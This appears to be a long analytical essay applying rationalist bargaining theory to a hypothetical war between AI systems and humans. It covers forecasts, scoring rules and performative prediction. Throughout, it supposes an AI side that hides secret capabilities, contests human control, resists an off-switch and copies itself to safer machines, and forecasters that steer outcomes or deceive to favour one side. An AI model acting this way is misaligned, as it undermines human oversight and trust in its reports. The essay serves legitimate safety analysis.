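In Goldstein's example, A has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, so p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, and each prefers any share above 0.4 to war. B gets more than 0.4 when A gets less than 0.6, so both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. These divisions are the bargaining range.

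In general, A's share can range from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The width of this range is d whatever the odds, because the two sides are dividing what the war would have destroyed. Goldstein's preprint gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which must be a misprint, because that is the value of fighting to B and would put both ends of the range at 0.4 in the example.

The odds determine where the range lies. If A's chance of winning were 30% instead of 50%, the range would run from 0.24 to 0.44. Each ten-point change in the forecast moves both ends by 0.08, so each side has a reason to want a forecast that favours it, even if neither wants a war.

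Fearon's own version separates the costs of war from the prize. Two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The loser in this version ends up $20 worse off than before the fight, which seems closer to real wars.

Fearon assumes that each side has some true probability of winning, even if the sides estimate it differently, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. He thinks the last assumption usually holds because states can add money or other issues to a deal. It may be less likely to hold if the dispute is about whether humans can switch an AI system off.

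### How much disagreement peace can survive

Now suppose the two sides have different estimates. A thinks it would win with probability a, and B thinks A would win with probability b. A will not accept less than a(1 − d), and B will not let A have more than 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d). There is no division that both prefer to war if

a(1 − d) > 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d).

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − d gives a + 1 − b > 1/(1 − d), which is the same as

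a − b > d/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the two sides can disagree by up to 25 percentage points before the range disappears. If A puts its chances at 60% and B puts A's chances at 40%, A insists on at least 0.48 and B will concede up to 0.52, which leaves a little room. If the estimates are 65% and 35%, A insists on at least 0.52 and B will concede only 0.48.

Only optimism does this damage. If each side thinks the other would probably win, the range gets wider. The permitted gap also grows quickly with the destructiveness of the war:

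| Fraction of the pot that war destroys | Largest disagreement that leaves a range |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 5 points |
| 10% | about 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 33% | about 50 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

If a war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, two sides that were each certain of victory could still both gain from a settlement, so precise forecasts matter most when a war would destroy little of it.

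A forecast that both sides read can help even if it is inexact and neither side fully believes it. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70% and the human side puts the AI side's chance at 25%. This gap of 45 points is too wide for a bargaining range when d = 0.2. If a forecaster publishes 50% and each side moves halfway towards it, their estimates become 60% and 37.5%, and the gap of 22.5 points leaves a narrow range. A forecast of 30% would have narrowed the gap by the same amount. For a range to exist, it matters only that both sides move towards the same number, though which number it is affects who gets what.

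### Why AI and humans might disagree

Goldstein argues that the odds of an AI–human war would be unusually hard to estimate. Benchmarks measure things like the percentage of multiple-choice questions a system answers correctly, and there is no obvious way to convert that into a chance of victory. The fighting might be mostly digital, over access to information or control of large parts of the internet, and there is little record of such conflicts. Biological weapons might have no effect on an AI. Developers have little insight into how AI systems reach their goals, and the systems can use surprising strategies in unfamiliar conditions and may make decisions in nanoseconds. Above all, there has never been an AI–human war, whereas human rivals have often fought each other before.

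*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes a similar problem between states. With satellites, a state can count an adversary's weapons and estimate the capacity of its data centres, but it can't see which algorithms are running inside. A few spies in the leading AI project would reveal much more.

Goldstein admits that none of this shows that the two sides would disagree. They might find the question equally hard and both settle on 50%. He therefore adds some reasons to expect their estimates to differ:

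- AIs and humans may analyse the same data in different ways.
- People who think of AI systems as docile tools may treat human victory as certain.
- Each side has a reason to bluff about its strength, and bluffs may work better when nobody has a good estimate to begin with.

Overconfidence would be especially damaging. If the human side puts the AI side's chances of winning at zero and d = 0.2, the bargaining range disappears once the AI side puts its chances above 25%. An AI side that thought it had nearly a 75% chance of losing would still rather fight than accept the most the humans would offer.

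How much a published forecast could help depends on why the sides disagree. Fearon, following Harsanyi, holds that fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same odds. If they disagree, either one of them knows something the other doesn't, or they are not fully rational, perhaps because war is too complicated for them to analyse well. A trusted forecaster with better methods could reduce disagreement that comes from complexity without revealing anybody's secrets. If the disagreement comes from secrets, the forecaster has to know them and reveal some of what it knows through the forecast.

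Fearon suspects that complexity may be the more important cause. If hidden strength often decided wars, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should conclude that the enemy was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way about their chances of winning, although they often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. This is encouraging for forecasters, but the evidence comes from crises between human governments, whose armies are much more alike than an army and an AI system.

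### What publication gives away

Fearon's example of secret strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to far more than 100%. Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan would not dare to fight. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew much more than Russia did about how well the largely untested Japanese army could fight.

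Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake by telling them, because they had no reason to believe a rival's boasts about its army. Explaining how it planned to win might have convinced them, but it would also have helped them prepare. The Russians would have believed a forecaster that both governments trusted, but revealing the plan would still have changed the odds.

An AI side with a secret way into the other side's power grid would face the same difficulty. Suppose the secret raises its chance of winning from 30% to 60%, but the humans, who don't know about it, still believe 30%. With d = 0.2, this disagreement leaves no bargaining range. If a forecaster publishes 60% and explains why, the humans repair the grid and the AI side's chance falls back to 30%. The forecast is now wrong, and the smallest share the AI side would accept instead of fighting has fallen from 0.48 to 0.24. The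 AI side would foresee this, so it would try to keep the forecaster from learning the secret.

Even if the forecaster published only the number, the humans would infer from a surprisingly high one that there was something to look for. Suppose the AI side's real chances are 60% if the humans don't search, and the search lowers them by five points for every ten points by which the forecast exceeds 30%. A forecast of 60% would then reduce those chances to 45%. The self-consistent forecast is 50%, because it prompts just enough searching to lower the chances to 50%.

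Publishing a forecast of 50% would restore the bargaining range, now from 0.4 to 0.6. The AI side might welcome this, because without the forecast it faces a war worth 0.48 to it on average, and with the forecast it might negotiate a share of 0.5 or more. Whether it cooperates depends on how well it expects to bargain.

#### Reasons to keep a rival guessing

Secrecy can be useful even to a side with no special weapon to hide. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Meirowitz and Sartori argued that rivals have reason to keep each other uncertain about how heavily they have armed, even though this uncertainty can lead to war.

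The logic resembles that of the train game. If B is sure that A has armed, B will make concessions without testing A's strength, so A could save money by secretly not arming. If B is sure that A hasn't armed, B will demand a lot, so A would gain by secretly arming. Neither expectation can last, and A does best to remain unpredictable. B will then sometimes make a harsh demand when A has armed, and A will fight.

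Fearon and Goldstein mostly treat uncertainty about strength as something the sides start with, but here the sides create it. A forecaster who removed that uncertainty would undo a choice each side had made. Each side might agree to reveal its arms if the other did too, but would still gain by hiding a few.

#### Announcements and costly signals

Fearon proved, in a simple bargaining model, that two sides don't reduce the risk of war by announcing how strong they are or how much they would fight for, if they can make these announcements without risk or sacrifice. The proof assumes that the side making demands does not choose among them at random. Whatever a side's true position, it would make whichever announcement won it the best terms, so its opponent learns nothing. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. A German minister had already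 written that there would be "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and the warnings made little difference.

A state can convince a rival of its strength or resolve by doing something expensive or dangerous, such as mobilising troops, because a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to do it. But such signals can bring war closer. If both sides trusted a forecaster, it could give them the same information more safely, which may be the best argument for having one.

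#### Forecasts of victory and forecasts of war

A forecast can also create a dispute. Suppose an AI side controls 10% of the resources, and both sides think it would win a war with probability 10%. With d = 0.2, fighting is worth 0.08 to the AI side, less than the 0.1 it already holds, so it has no reason to start a war. If a credible forecast puts its chances at 50%, fighting becomes worth 0.4, and the humans have to give up a large share of what they hold to keep the peace. The two sides still have a bargaining range, but their old division lies outside it.

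If the two sides settle, the forecast of who would have won can still be true, but a forecast that war was 90% likely looks wrong, even if fear of war led them to negotiate.

There is also reason to doubt that anyone could forecast a particular war with much confidence. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that rationalist theories make the start of war partly random, so explaining one war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If both sides know of something that would make them fight, they can account for it when they bargain. They could do the same with anything a forecaster discovered and published, as long as they could bargain over it.

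### Can both sides knowingly expect to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay object that rational rivals could not both remain optimistic once they knew they were about to fight.

They illustrate the point with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins a point from the lower, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. At first sight, each should play with a 4 or more. The argument then continues:

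1. Alice realises that Bob will play only with a 4 or more. Her own 4 can at best tie, so she should play only with a 5 or 6.
2. Bob reasons in the same way, so he too plays only with a 5 or 6. Now a 5 can at best tie.
3. Both should therefore play only with a 6. But then they would always tie and lose the fee, so neither should play at all.

If Bob is willing to bet against Alice, she should be less confident in her private information, because he may know something she doesn't. Likewise, a government with a favorable report on its own army should consider what the enemy might know that makes it willing to fight.

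Fey and Ramsay prove a general version. If each side chooses war over a settlement, its average chance of winning, across all the situations in which war would occur, must exceed its average share of the settlement by at least its cost of fighting. The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares, so the total advantage of war is 1 − 1 = 0. Their combined costs are positive and therefore larger than this, so both sides can't choose war.

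The theorem requires that both sides know when war is about to occur, that either can choose a settlement instead, and that they disagree only because they have different information. It still holds if they sometimes ignore bad news. But if their starting assumptions differ for reasons that no information explains, war may be possible again. Goldstein worries about AIs and humans analysing evidence differently, which may be a difference of this kind. An AI side and a human side could each know that the other expected to win, and attribute that to the other's faulty reasoning.

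#### The reply from Slantchev and Tarar

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar reject the assumption that either side can choose a settlement, because it lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight than accept the terms. They think it unsurprising that wars don't happen in such a model, and say the result has nothing to do with optimism.

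In the model they prefer, one side makes a final offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the humans make the offer and that war costs each side 0.1. The AI side knows whether it is strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. A strong AI side will accept 0.5 or more, and a weak one will accept 0.1 or more. The humans have two sensible offers:

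- If they offer 0.5, the AI side always accepts and they keep 0.5.
- If they offer 0.1, a weak AI side accepts and they keep 0.9. A strong one fights, and the war is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to them.

The low offer is better for the humans if they think there is less than a two-thirds chance that the AI side is strong. War then breaks out if the AI side is in fact strong. Slantchev and Tarar call the humans optimistic when they are confident enough to make the low offer, and the AI side optimistic when it is strong. In this model, war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic.

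This weakens the earlier conclusion that a rough forecast is good enough, because a side may gamble on getting better terms even when a peaceful bargain is possible. Suppose the humans think there is a 60% chance that the AI side is strong. Averaging over both possibilities, they think it would win a war 44% of the time. A strong AI side knows it would win 60% of the time. The gap of 16 points is smaller than the 20 points the two sides would together lose by fighting, so some divisions would still satisfy both. But the humans expect 0.54 from the low offer and only 0.5 from the generous one, so they make the low offer and run a 60% risk of war.

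A forecaster who published 44% here would be calibrated but would not help, since the humans already believe that number. A useful forecast has to help them tell whether the AI side they face is strong or weak. If the forecaster gets this right 80% of the time, the humans make the generous offer when the forecast is "strong" and the low one when it is "weak". War then occurs only when the forecaster mistakes a strong AI side for a weak one, which reduces the risk of war from 60% to 12%.

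#### The hot line

Fey and Ramsay object to models of this kind. Once the AI side has rejected the low offer, the humans know that it is strong, and they would like to offer more. War occurs only because the model's rules don't let them. Fey and Ramsay say that if the two sides had a hot line, at least one of them would always want to call the other with a proposal that would be accepted.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that this need not happen when there are more than two levels of strength. After one rejection, the humans could conclude that the AI side was moderately strong and make another offer that was too low. They also show that the side content with the current division never concedes anything if it can always prevent a war by keeping the talks going. Real crises have deadlines, though, because a dissatisfied side can lose patience and attack.

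On this point Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right, since either side in an AI–human conflict could probably start a war without the other's consent. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) later considered models in which either side can choose to fight, and argued that mutual optimism is then neither always necessary nor sufficient for war. As in the dice example, though, a rival's willingness to fight is still evidence about its strength. A public forecast might bring that evidence to the attention of leaders who, as Fearon observed, seem not to draw the inference themselves.

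Forecasting the winner would not remove every reason to gamble. Fearon points out that two sides can agree exactly on the odds and still fight if one misjudges how much the other would mind its losses in a war. Governments have some idea of how much other governments mind losing soldiers and cities, but much less idea of how much an AI system would mind losing some of its copies. The system would also have a reason to claim that it didn't mind at all.

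### Settling the dispute by simulated war

The two sides could agree to simulate the war and treat the result as binding, instead of bargaining on a forecast. Nobody would die and nothing would be destroyed. With even odds, a simulated war for the whole pot is worth 0.5 to each side on average, compared with 0.4 for a real one.

After the simulation, the loser is supposed to hand over everything, but it still has its army, and a real war is still worth 0.4 to it. Without someone to enforce the result, it would fight. The sides could avoid this by lowering the stakes of the simulation. If the winner got 0.6 and the loser 0.4, the loser would have nothing to gain from war.

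More generally, the stakes can't be larger than the bargaining range. A would get p(1 − d) if it lost the simulation and d more if it won. Since it wins with probability p, its average share is p(1 − d) + pd = p. The two sides could get the same average result by giving A a share of p in the first place, so if they already agree on the odds, the simulation only adds risk.

A simulation is more useful when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose each believes it would win with probability 65%. With d = 0.2, no fixed division satisfies both, because each insists on at least 0.52. But each would agree to a simulation that gave the winner 0.6 and the loser 0.4, because its overconfidence leads it to expect an average of 0.53. The agreement survives only if the loser then lowers its estimate of its chances in a war to 50% or less. If it blamed the simulator instead, it would go to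 war.

The simulator would also need to know both sides' secrets. The AI side might win the simulated war by using a hidden weakness in the power grid. If the humans could examine the simulation, they would repair the weakness and then have better odds in a real war than in the simulated one. If they couldn't, they would have to accept a defeat that nobody could explain to them. Each side would also want to exaggerate its strength when supplying information.

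Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars among themselves. Those families expected to deal with each other again, and no single contract decided whether a family survived. A simulated war might similarly settle small disputes between AI systems and humans, but it seems much less likely to settle a dispute over which of them would be in control.

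### When agreed odds cause a war

Disagreement about strength can lead two sides to fight, but Fearon shows that they can also fight because they agree about how their strength will change.

Suppose a dispute lasts for two equal periods, with a pot worth 1 in each. A war in the first period destroys a fifth of each pot, and the winner takes what is left of both. In each period, the AI side offers the humans just enough to keep them from attacking. If the humans attack in the first period, they win with probability 80%, so attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to them.

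Now suppose a forecaster publishes, correctly, that the humans' chance of winning will fall to 10% by the second period. A war at that point would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to them, so that is all the AI side will offer then. In the first period it can give them at most the whole pot, which is worth 1. The humans can therefore get at most 1.08 from peace, and they do better by attacking.

If the forecast for the second period is 40% instead, the AI side will have to offer them 0.32. Peace can then be worth up to 1.32, and the humans have no reason to attack. The dividing line is 35%:

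| Forecast of the humans' later chance of winning | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 35% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 40% | 1.28 | 1.32 |

In the 10% case, both sides would prefer some deals to war. The AI side could, for example, give the humans the whole pot in the first period and promise them 0.3 in the second. The humans would then get 1.30 in total and the AI side 0.70, whereas a war would leave the AI side with only 0.32. But by the second period the AI side would have no reason to keep its promise, and the humans would be too weak to force it to. This is called a commitment problem, because the deal fails only if the humans can't trust the AI side to keep it.

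An accurate public forecast makes things worse here. If the humans had wrongly believed their later chance of winning would be 60%, they could have gotten up to 1.48 from peace and would have stayed at peace. The forecast of 10% gives them a reason to attack while they can still win. Once they attack, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. A forecaster who mainly wanted to prevent war would be tempted to publish 40% whatever the truth was.

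Fearon stresses that a declining side may go to war even if it does not fear an attack. In the example, the humans fight to avoid the worse peace they would have to accept later. Fearon thinks German leaders had a similar motive in 1914, when they expected Russia to become much stronger, though he doubts that this motive alone caused the war.

Goldstein expects power to shift towards AI systems, partly because developers can improve them fairly predictably with more data and computing power. Some abilities may also appear suddenly as systems grow, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. Sudden changes worry him most, because rational rivals may be able to adjust their bargains to gradual ones. In the example above, the humans can tolerate a fall from 80% to 40% in one period but not a fall to 10%.

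#### Limiting the shift

One remedy is to limit how fast AI systems improve, and the AI side might have reason to agree. Suppose it could commit to keeping the humans' later chance of winning at 40%. It would then have to give the humans a total of 1.28 over the two periods to stop them from attacking. That would leave the AI side with 0.72, more than twice what it would get from war. Fearon notes that rising powers can have this incentive to limit or give away some of their new strength.

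A conditional forecast could help the two sides see this. The forecaster might publish that the humans' chance of winning later would be 40% with a certain limit on AI development and 10% without it. This would give both sides a reason to negotiate the limit, though they would still need a way to check that the AI side kept to it.

Some limits would create the same problem in reverse. Goldstein considers a bargain over an off-switch. An AI side that accepts one immediately becomes weaker and has to trust the humans not to use their new advantage to demand more. A forecast of exactly how much weaker it would become might make it less willing to accept. He raises a similar concern about letting AI systems improve themselves, since even limited permission would shift some power to them.

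#### Who strikes first

The odds may also depend on who attacks first. Suppose both sides agree that the AI side would win with probability 70% if it struck first and 40% if the humans did, and that each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. The AI side will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The humans will keep it only if the AI side's share is at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. No division satisfies both, even though any advantage one side gets from striking first is the other side's loss.

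Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to rule out peace by itself, but thinks it can make other causes of war more dangerous. Publishing a single figure for the AI side's chances, such as 55%, would hide this advantage. Publishing its chances if it strikes first and if its opponent does would be more accurate, and would also show each side how much it stood to lose by waiting.

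### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's last main concern is that an AI–human war might be hard to limit once it had started. Here a public forecast could do some good by being self-fulfilling. He gives each side a choice between limited and total war, with these payoffs:

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **A fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

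Each side wants to observe limits only if it expects the other to. If A thinks that B will fight a limited war with probability s, limited war is worth 0.4s to A and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2s, so limited war is better if s is above one half. If both sides believed a forecast that each had, say, an 80% chance of observing limits, both would observe them, but if they believed a forecast of 20%, both would choose total war. If neither side chooses at random, the only self-consistent forecasts are that both will certainly observe limits and that neither will.

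To predict restraint, a forecaster would have to say what the limits were. Human enemies have often relied on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, such as a river, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and other weapons, which both sides recognise without negotiating. Many of these work because each side has something similar to lose. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and that their data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests creating substitutes, such as giving AI systems their own territory or publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of AI computers. A forecast that each side would spare the other's "cities" would mean little until they had agreed on such a list.

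## Forecasters who steer the outcome or take a side

If two sides would fight a limited war when they expect restraint and a total war when they don't, whoever publishes the forecast partly decides which war they fight. A forecaster could use this influence to help one side. It could also steer the outcome to improve its own record, which the usual ways of rewarding accuracy encourage.

### Why a correct forecast can score badly

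People who reward forecasters usually choose a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is one example. If the chance of war is 50% whatever anyone publishes, a forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.5, so the forecaster does better by reporting 50%.

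Now suppose that the forecast matters, and that the chance of war after both sides have read a forecast of x is R(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. The only self-consistent forecast is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. It is also the worst-scoring forecast available:

| Published chance of war | Resulting chance of war | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
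| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The expected squared error is (x − R)² + R(1 − R), where x is the forecast and R is the actual chance of war. The first term measures the gap between the forecast and the actual chance, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. A forecast of 50% has no gap, but it leaves the uncertainty at its maximum of 0.25. A forecast of 100% makes the actual chance 90%, so the gap adds 0.01 to the error, but the uncertainty falls to 0.09. A forecast of 0% does equally well, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would have no preference between making war very likely and making it very unlikely.

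Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve this. They assume that the forecaster knows R and maximises its expected score, and that whoever sets the rule doesn't know R. Their Proposition 1 covers every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only the honest report scores best when reports don't affect the outcome. For any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, some response function makes it the only self-consistent forecast, yet gives another report a better expected score. Under that function, the outcome moves by less than the forecast does, so repeated revision would lead to the self-consistent forecast, but the forecaster still avoids it because another report scores better.

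The proof begins with a world in which an event's probability always equals the forecast. A strictly proper rule still gives some of these correct forecasts better scores than others. With squared error, a correct forecast of 90% has a better expected score than a correct forecast of 50%. The proof then moves every probability slightly towards one chosen forecast, which becomes the only self-consistent one. If the shift is small enough, a forecast that previously scored better than the chosen one still does, although it is now slightly wrong. The war example has this form, with each probability moved one fifth of the way towards 50%.

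Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if R is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring report will almost certainly not be a self-consistent forecast between 0% and 100%.

### How far the forecaster strays

The problem arises even when readers react weakly. Suppose the self-consistent forecast of war is 80%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of war by a fifth of a point. The best-scoring report is then 90%, which makes the chance of war 82%. If each added point instead lowered the chance by a fifth of a point, because warnings made both sides more careful, the best-scoring report would be about 76% and the chance of war about 81%. In both cases, a forecaster who gives the best-scoring report misleads readers and makes war slightly more likely, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of war is nearer to 100%.

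When war is already unlikely, the same incentive pushes towards peace. If the self-consistent forecast were 20% and forecasts were mildly self-fulfilling, the forecaster would publish 10%, lowering the chance of war to 18%. The forecaster would do this only because peace is the more predictable outcome here. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the extreme version of the worry, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

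Oesterheld and colleagues limit how far off such a forecast can be, assuming that a one-point change in it never moves the chance of the event by more than L points. If the forecaster is scored by squared error, the published figure can differ from the resulting chance by at most L/2. If L is also below 1, the figure can differ from the self-consistent forecast, the one that equals the chance it produces, by at most L/(2(1 − L)). These limits are 10 and 12.5 percentage points for L = 0.2, and 25 and 50 points for L = 0.5. In the second case, the actual differences can come very close to both limits. If the self-consistent forecast is 51%, the forecaster scores best by publishing 100%, which produces a chance of about 75%. For L of 1 or more, there is no useful limit on the distance from a self-consistent forecast, and frightened governments may well react that sharply.

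They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response functions. The average distance between the published and resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

For a yes-or-no question, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if L is known, but it must penalize mistakes at some probabilities far more than at others. With the exponential type of rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use, and L = 0.8, limiting the error to five points means penalizing a small mistake near 67% about 14 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Limiting it to one point raises that ratio to roughly 600,000. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect to some degree, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when a question has three or more outcomes,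 such as war, armed standoff or settlement.

### Would a forecaster learn to steer?

All of this assumes a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, a start-up builds a system designed only to predict, and people begin to worry that it might learn to make its predictions come true. The obvious reply is that developers train such a system on past events, which its predictions can't change, so training never rewards steering.

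Hudson lists several ways steering could appear anyway. A system might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. It might learn from past data to optimize its score, and continue to do so once its predictions affect outcomes. Competition between forecasters could also produce steering. If governments keep whichever forecaster has the best record, and exaggerated forecasts partly fulfil themselves, forecasters who exaggerate will tend to be kept even if none of them intends to influence anything.

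A forecaster may steer the outcome even without an incentive. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a post about the system in Demski's story, considers a predictor with information about a forecaster whose predictions always seem to come true. The predictor can end up forecasting almost any future, because once it considers a scenario in which that forecaster predicts a war, it rates the war as likely. The post attributes this to the belief in such superpredictors, combined with a method that keeps revising a story until it looks plausible.

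No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether real language models steer outcomes through their forecasts. Researchers could run a simple test by telling a model that its squared error determines its reward and that readers' responses to a forecast of x will make the event's probability 0.1 + 0.8x, then checking whether it answers 50% or something near 0% or 100%. On a control group of questions, they would tell the model that nobody will read its answer. The nearest evidence comes from small artificial settings, such as Hudson's, where models did learn to steer. But Hudson built the reward for steering into their training, so the result is weak evidence about whether ordinary training would teach models to steer.

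### Two forecasts that would both come true

Suppose that, for the two nations that arm when they expect war, a forecast of a 5% chance of war would be accurate if published, and so would a forecast of 90%. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them, so publishing one means choosing whether war is likely, even if the forecaster thinks of it as reporting.

Choosing between them by expected score is possible, but squared error favors whichever forecast is closer to certainty, which is a bad reason to prefer it. The expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the 90% forecast, so a forecaster choosing by score would pick peace. If the two self-consistent forecasts had been 10% and 95%, it would have picked war. With 10% and 90%, as in a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, squared error gives a tie. That example also has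 a self-consistent forecast of 60%, which the forecaster would never choose, because every strictly proper scoring rule gives a better expected score to at least one of the two outer forecasts.

Developers could instead use methods such as repeated retraining, which can lead to a self-consistent forecast. If there are several such forecasts, accidents such as the starting point determine which one the method reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting the forecaster choose among them to improve its score. That seems right for most questions, but for war it would leave a very important decision to chance.

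*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a preprint, warns that any rule for choosing among self-fulfilling answers gives the system discretion, which a capable system could use to steer towards outcomes it prefers. It proposes that the system publish a set of probabilities instead of a single one, with the set selected by a fixed mathematical procedure. In the war example, the two sides might learn that both 5% and 90% were possible and that the result depended on what they expected. That would be honest and perhaps useful, but each side would still have to guess how the other had interpreted it.

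Both sides might do better to agree beforehand that the forecaster should publish the self-consistent forecast with the lowest chance of war. Neither would be deceived, since the forecast would still be accurate after both had reacted to it. The agreement fails if they suspect the forecaster of publishing 5% when 5% is not self-consistent. It also would not help where the self-consistent forecasts favour different sides, as in Chicken, where each driver wants the forecast in which the other swerves.

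### Forecasters with a stake in the outcome

Forecasters often have something to gain besides a good score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, notes that firms whose predictions strongly influence people can steer them towards more profitable outcomes for the firm. The legal scholar Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, discusses forecasters who invest on their own predictions, with Warren Buffett as the main example. Investing makes these forecasters more credible, because a bad prediction will lose them money. It can also make the prediction come true for a while, since other investors copy Buffett's purchases and push up the price.

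A prediction can also defeat itself. In Levmore's example, Buffett avoids private equity (investment in companies whose shares are not publicly traded) because he thinks it is overvalued, and his followers withdraw their money. Private equity firms then have less to invest and keep only their best prospects, so their rate of return rises and Buffett looks wrong. Levmore admits that this would be hard to show with data. He adds that an oracle that mainly wanted the economy to do well would not mind being wrong in this way, and that its reputation would suffer less than if it had traded against its own predictions.

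A forecaster that predicted war and had bought shares in arms manufacturers would plainly believe its forecast, but it would also profit from frightening both sides into arming. A financial stake in peace would be less dangerous, though it would give the forecaster a reason to play down real threats. Levmore's remark about trading suggests checking whether the forecaster's own side acts as if it believed the forecast. An AI system that put the chance of war at 2% would deserve little trust if other AI systems on its side were hurriedly copying themselves to safer computers.

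#### How much a biased forecaster can credibly say

Economists call talk that carries no such cost "cheap talk". The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. An informed sender gives a free message that the receiver can't check, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose the AI side's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the forecaster knows it. The humans want to concede a share of the disputed resources equal to that chance, since conceding less risks war and conceding more is wasteful. The forecaster favours the AI side and wants the humans to concede b more than they would like. For both the humans and the forecaster, the loss is the square of the difference between the actual concession and the one they want.

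If the humans believed every forecast, the forecaster would always exaggerate. They therefore can't take exact figures at face value, but rough statements can still be credible. With b = 0.1, the forecaster can convey at most whether the AI side's chance is above or below 30%. The humans concede the average for the reported range, which is 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". If the true chance is exactly 30%, the forecaster wants them to concede 0.4, halfway between those amounts, so it is indifferent between the two reports. If the chance is lower, 0.15 is closer to what it wants, so it tells the truth.

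| Forecaster's bias b | Ranges it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0–4%, 4–16%, 16–36%, 36–64%, 64–100% |
| 0.1 | 0–30%, 30–100% |
| 0.25 or more | none |

These are the best cases. The humans might also ignore everything the forecaster says, and then it has no reason to say anything informative. Even with a small bias, the ranges are narrow only where the AI side is weak. Claims of strength have to be vague, because a lying forecaster would also claim strength.

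In a zero-sum game, cheap talk is no use to the receiver. If Holmes acted differently depending on the message, a forecaster working for Moriarty would always send the one that was worst for Holmes, so Holmes could do at least as well by ignoring every message. War is rarely zero-sum, but the two sides have opposite interests in how to divide what they are disputing, and forecasts of who would win affect that division.

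#### An AI forecasting a war between AIs and humans

In the model, the humans know b, but in reality they would have to guess how far an AI forecaster sympathised with the AI side, and they might suspect a large bias in a system that had none. Their suspicion would be reasonable if the forecaster ran on the same underlying model as some of the AI systems in the dispute. The AI side could be just as suspicious of a forecaster that a human company had trained and could retrain. An impartial forecaster can therefore be useless for bargaining if neither side can tell that it is impartial.

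A good record is limited evidence that a forecaster will be honest about a war over control. Forecasters who care about their reputations have a reason to be honest about the next question when many more will follow. But a war over control might be the last question that mattered, and a partisan forecaster could build up trust for years in order to exploit it then. Even a partisan without such a plan would forecast harvests and elections honestly for years if they had nothing to gain by lying about them.

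Some claims from such a forecaster are more suspect than others. Both sides would want to know if a faulty sensor was about to report an attack that wasn't happening, so an AI forecaster would have little reason to lie about it unless its side wanted the war. Its estimate of the AI side's chances of winning is the most suspect, followed by its estimate of the humans' losses in a war, because a high figure for either would encourage the humans to concede more.

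### Removing the reward for steering

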